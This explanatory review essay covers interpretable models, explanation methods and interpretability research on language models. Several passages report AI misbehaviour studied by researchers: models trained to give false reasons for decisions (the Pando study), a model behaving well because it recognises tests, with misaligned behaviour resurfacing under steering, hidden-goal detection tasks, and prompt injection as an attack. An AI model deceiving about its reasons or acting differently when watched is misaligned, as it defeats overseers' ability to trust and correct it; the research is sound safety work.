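Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs. If the people entering them get 1% wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error. Her alternative uses three rules to predict who will be arrested within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

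The main dispute is whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they *necessarily* are. She says simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as a bank's records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the models, then finding and correcting problems in the data. So a readable model may end up more accurate, because people can see how to improve it.

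This is good evidence that a developer should try an interpretable model first, but it doesn't show that one will always be as accurate as a black-box model. Much of the evidence comes from Rudin's own projects. COMPAS is also a weak baseline, because experts designed it by hand instead of fitting it to data by machine learning. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy.

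Simplicity can also have a cost that average accuracy hides. The method behind her three rules minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. It would therefore leave out a sound rule that matters to only one applicant in 200. The omission would barely change the bank's overall accuracy, but those applicants could all get the wrong decision.

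Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can also take more expertise and computation to build, and that a company can't easily charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. These reports would help settle the argument about accuracy case by case.

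Chen and colleagues point out that people should evaluate an explanation the same way whether it is built into an interpretable model or computed afterwards. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that users of an interpretable model must still work out the alternatives and their trade-offs themselves. His larger complaint is that giving people one recommendation and then justifying it encourages them to fixate on it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whichever options the user is considering and need not recommend any of them.

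In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the software narrows these to three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software lists as evidence for that diagnosis the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding. It lists as evidence against it the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

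Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 laypeople, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature x supported a price class h by the weight of evidence:

log [ P(x given h) / P(x given any other class) ]

If 40% of high-priced houses have a feature and 10% of the others do, the ratio is 4, so the feature counts in favour of a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, so the feature counts against a high price.

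One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence about all three classes and no prediction. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses. The Brier score in the table measures how well people's stated confidence matched whether they were right, and lower is better:

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all classes |
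|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People given evidence on all three classes had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups and took no longer. They followed far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a prediction, but they also departed from more correct ones.

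Whether that is a good exchange depends on how accurate the model is. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would avoid a wrong prediction in about 2 more cases out of 100 and reject a right one in about 6 more. Above an accuracy of about 76%, the evidence would lead to more mistakes than the recommendation would. Le and colleagues also didn't give any participants a confidence score with the prediction. Evidence on all classes lets people see when two are close, but a confidence score might have shown this more simply.

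Evidence can also mislead. For one house, every feature supported a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all price classes chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Miller recommends his approach for consequential decisions that people have time to consider, and admits that users may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The approach also helps Dana's loan officer less than it helps a doctor with three possible diagnoses. When there are only two outcomes, evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other, so a list of positive and negative weights already shows the evidence for both.

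### Idealisations with known limits

Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong wherever it differs from the model would also count against much of physics. Fleisher (2022) defends simplified explanations as idealisations of the kind science uses. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period, for example, assumes tiny swings. It is false for every real pendulum, but it correctly shows that the period depends on length and not on weight.

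This is a good reply to anyone who rejects LIME just because its surrogate is simpler than the model. An explanation with three features is easier to use than one with sixty, and what it leaves out may not matter to the reader. But physicists know how far they can trust the pendulum formula. For swings of 20 degrees to each side, it is less than 1% off, while at 90 degrees the true period is about 18% longer than the formula gives. Someone who receives a LIME explanation usually has no comparable information about its error.

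Showing the user the surrogate's error, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, would solve part of the problem. The user would also need to know what the explanation leaves out. For example, a summary of Dana's three largest scores would omit the branch code.

The proposals can therefore be combined, and the best choice depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Most suitable standard | What to ask for in practice |
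|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Value for a decision | More faults found and a better repaired model than with simpler checks; a readable model if it is accurate enough |
| Deciding when to rely on a prediction | Value for a decision | Better decisions than with a confidence score alone; evidence on each option when there are several |
| Justifying a decision | A true answer to a stated question | Reasons read from an interpretable model, or checked by running the model again |
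| Learning about the world | An idealisation with known limits | A stated error, and an independent test of any hypothesis |
| Describing what a model computes | A true answer to a stated question | The question, the comparison group and the range of inputs for which the answer holds |

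## Do the same questions arise for language models and research on their internals?

The bank's loan model takes six features and returns one number, while a language model takes up to many thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and writes text one token at a time. People want explanations of a language model's output for the same reasons as before, but attributions are harder to compute and interpret. Researchers who study the internals of these models have also begun to argue about what their work is for, in much the same terms as the critics of LIME and SHAP.

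### What changes when the output is a text

An attribution method needs a number to explain. For a language model, it is usually the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. If X is the question, C is the accompanying material and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response Y, that probability is a product:

p(Y | C, X) = p(y₁ | C, X) · p(y₂ | C, X, y₁) · … · p(y_T | C, X, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

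This number measures how likely one particular wording is. Removing a sentence from the input may change the wording a lot without changing the answer.

Each token also depends on the tokens the model has already written. Suppose a loan officer enters monthly debts of $1,200 and a monthly income of $4,000, and asks whether the applicant meets a 35% debt-to-income limit. The model writes, "The ratio is 30%, so she passes." To explain the word "passes", a method might delete the $1,200 from the prompt but keep the model's earlier words. The 30% is still there, so the probability of "passes" hardly changes and the debts get a low score, although the answer depended on them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises existing methods for counting only the prompt's direct influence. It proposes drawing a graph of how the prompt and earlier output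 influence each token, and combining the influence along the graph's paths.

Deleting words can also produce sentences nobody would write, or reverse their meaning ("she did not miss a payment" without the "not"). This is the old problem of impossible inputs. Scoring whole passages reduces it, because a text with one passage missing usually still reads normally. It also takes less computation, since twenty passages have about a million subsets, which is still too many to run but far fewer than the subsets of 5,000 tokens.

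### Tracing an answer to its sources

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. Context attribution scores each passage by how much it contributed to the answer. *TracLLM* (2025) lists three uses: debugging such systems, showing users the sources of an answer so that they trust it more, and finding the text responsible after an attack such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a document.

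ContextCite (2024) is close to LIME, with passages as features. It hides random sets of passages, records the log-probability of the original answer each time, and fits a weighted sum with few non-zero weights to the results. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each passage in turn. TracLLM adds a guided search to such scores to handle long inputs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which sets of passages to try next. The researchers report up to 30% fewer model runs, with attributions at least as good as those of existing methods.

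Some of these methods do very well on the usual tests. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured how well the methods' scores predicted the effect of removing passages, where 1 is perfect. On a set of factual questions with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, ContextCite scored 0.97 and AttriBoT 0.88. But the test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to predict these effects, just as a deletion test favours an attribution method that fills in missing features the same way the test does.

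Trinh and colleagues were more concerned about facts that the model learned in training. If a passage contains such a fact, the model can give the same answer without the passage, which then gets a score near zero. The reader can't tell from the score whether the passage was irrelevant or repeated something the model had learned. A system that filters out low-scoring passages might discard the evidence a person needs to check the answer.

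To study this, they wrote a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a collection on which they then trained the models further, and three from a collection they kept out of that training. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from all six passages remained with only the three top-ranked ones, and how much disappeared without those three. They also compared each method's rankings before and after the extra training, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3 32B:

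| Method | Gain kept with the top three alone | Gain lost without the top three | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 78% | 19% | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 78% | 24% | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 100% | 44% | 0.37 |

TracLLM's top three passages were enough to recover the whole gain. The low figures in the next column don't necessarily mean the methods chose badly, because the other three passages may have contained the same information.

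Trinh and colleagues treat the low agreement in the last column as a failure because a passage supports an answer just as well after the model has learned its content. That reasoning holds if the user wants to know whether the passage *supports* the answer. But if she wants to know whether it *changed* the answer, a faithful score should fall once the model no longer needs the passage.

The researchers also adapted the methods to label each passage as old or new to the model. No method was right more than 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The methods weren't designed for this, and some of the "new" facts may have been in the models' original training data. Still, a low score isn't good evidence that the model relied on its training instead of the passage.

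### Asking the model for its reasons

An auditor can ask a language model, unlike the loan model, why it gave an answer. The reply may be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer, so she would like to know when asking is enough and when she needs a tool that examines the model itself.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this on 720 copies of a small language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained each copy to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten input fields. They also trained some copies to state their true rule and others to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and gave the rest no training in explaining their decisions. In one scenario, a model might decide based on the level of oversight and whether logging is on, but say it decided based on the user's trust score.

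Other language models then had to work out each rule from ten decisions and predict decisions on new inputs. Some also saw the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. When the stated reasons were true, they helped at least as much as any tool. When the reasons were false or missing, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. A related method, relevance patching, helped most.

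Three kinds of tool for studying a model's internals gave no reliable benefit. One reads the network's middle layers as if they were the last. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which express the network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned collection, in the hope that each pattern corresponds to a concept. The third traces chains of influence between internal components. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that such tools mostly picked up which fields were present and their values, whether or not the rule used them, while gradients identified the fields that affected the decision.

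They also prove that any tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output adds about the model's decision on a new input, beyond what that input, the ten examples and the stated reasons already provide. If the stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. Researchers who never ask the model for its reasons may therefore credit a tool with revealing something they could have learned by asking.

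This is a modest success for attribution, and it is useful in practice because an auditor usually can't tell whether a model's stated reasons are true. But the rules were very simple, the model was tiny by current standards, and language models rather than people made the predictions.

### The turn to practical goals

Mechanistic interpretability was a slightly more common topic than feature attribution in the recent conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. Concept-based explanations, which include work on sparse autoencoders, were the most common. Many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from that goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing problems that matter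 to safety and measuring progress on them with objective tasks.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. They were disappointed with the progress of reverse-engineering, including their own, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity using few patterns. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for their goals. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, and found it was mostly false.

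Researchers who use deletion scores have the same difficulty. The team's remedy is a "proxy task", a problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. The team would accept a proxy task only if success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal. They admit that researchers can overfit to these tasks too. A lie detector might pass a test by catching a model that writes "I should lie now" but miss subtler deception.

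They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had shown some. The model had become better at recognising tests, which led it to behave well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the network's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team caution that it is hard to show in such work that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

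This result fits a wider pattern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and others, on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A researcher who compared sparse autoencoders only with other interpretability methods would have missed this.

### Actionability as a standard

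Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether anyone can act on it. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions towards some goal outside interpretability, and if people wouldn't have made those decisions otherwise.

They rate actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Suppose a consultant studies the bank's model. The conclusion "These findings could support fairer lending" is low on both dimensions. The recommendation "Remove the branch code and retrain" is concrete but untested. If the bank follows it and the retrained model predicts repayment better for new applicants, the recommendation is high on both.

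Validation is essential because people can act on a bad explanation, as when a misleading heatmap leads a clinician to override a correct diagnosis. To validate an action, Orgad and colleagues ask for comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and for evidence that the action works in other settings and doesn't damage unrelated abilities. When the action is a person's decision, they want to know whether explanations improve it, which the decision values of Guo and colleagues measure.

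Orgad and colleagues describe three kinds of barrier:

- **Incentives.** Conferences accept papers for new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as mere engineering.
- **Methods.** Researchers often study small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single token, and don't compare their results with simpler alternatives. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submissions as not actionable enough.
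- **Deployment.** The tools take expertise that few outsiders have. Most also need access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private for the powerful models that raise the greatest safety concerns.

Some researchers object that safety is the only goal worth pursuing, because interpretability that improves performance could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes both safety and performance, but this doesn't remove the worry about speed. Others doubt that interpretability can beat simpler methods at all. Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that it can, but reply that the field is young and already has some successes.

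### The case for curiosity

Bau (2025) raised the remaining objection in *In Defense of Curiosity*, which responded to the Google DeepMind announcement with the story of Venetian glassmaking. As Orgad and colleagues summarise his position, curiosity-driven research deserves support because we can't yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights.

Some interpretability research has led to practical improvements. For example, some language models contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits their discovery with improving state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models. He also points to a 2013 attribution method that its inventors used to find a better image classifier. Orgad and colleagues mention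 an early account of how networks store facts, which proposed no particular action but later guided methods for editing what a model has learned.

These cases show that exploratory work can be useful, but they don't show how often it is. In a 2024 citation analysis that Orgad and colleagues also cite, Mosbach and others found that interpretability papers influence other researchers mostly through ideas, and that few papers citing this work credit it with a change to training, design or evaluation.

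Google DeepMind's team allow some research driven by curiosity. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that would validate the findings, and moving on if there isn't one. Bau's argument counts against this rule, since researchers following it might abandon a discovery whose use nobody can foresee. Orgad and colleagues are more lenient and accept that exploratory work needn't be useful immediately.

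Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work on model internals that pursues scientific understanding, because understanding can also be the purpose of research. Such work still has to make claims that could turn out to be false. For example, if a single direction in a network's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply, and researchers can test this even if nobody has a use for the answer.

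### Language models with attributions built in

Rudin's proposal to replace explanations with interpretable models is harder to follow for language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues say there is no known way to make many modern models, including large language models, interpretable by design. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have tried to build an interpretable language model, Steerling-8B. It has 8 billion parameters and attributes any part of its output to words in the input, named concepts and training data.

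Steerling learned to write by filling in masked words. A mask is therefore a familiar input that means "no information here", so the model can run with words missing without receiving text of a kind it never saw in training. To produce a token, the model first represents its internal state as a sum of concepts, each with a strength a_c and a direction v_c, plus a remainder r that the named concepts don't cover. In outline, the score for a possible next token y is:

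score(y) = Σ a_c (v_c · w_y) + r · w_y

Here w_y is the model's fixed vector for that token. Each term is the exact contribution of one concept, so the result is like Dana's table with concepts in place of features. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

Madsen and colleagues report these costs:

- The part of the network that handles concepts takes up 4% of the parameters. They calculate that this would fall below 1% in the largest current models.
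- They trained models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small loss of efficiency that didn't grow with scale.
- Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train.

The comparison with and without concepts is the best evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the last comparison also reflects the effect of less training. Preparing the data also took extra work, since the company had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens with them.

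An exact sum over concepts describes only the model's last step. A large network still computes how strongly each concept applies, so the model as a whole isn't readable. Nobody can read 33,000 concepts the way a loan officer reads a table of points, and a concept's label may not match what the model uses it for. Madsen and colleagues report that the match improves with scale, and that larger models route more of each prediction through named concepts and less through the remainder.

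Google DeepMind's team had written that they saw no sign that interpretable designs would become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Steerling's small overhead is evidence against this, but the figure of less than 1% is a projection from a model with 8 billion parameters.
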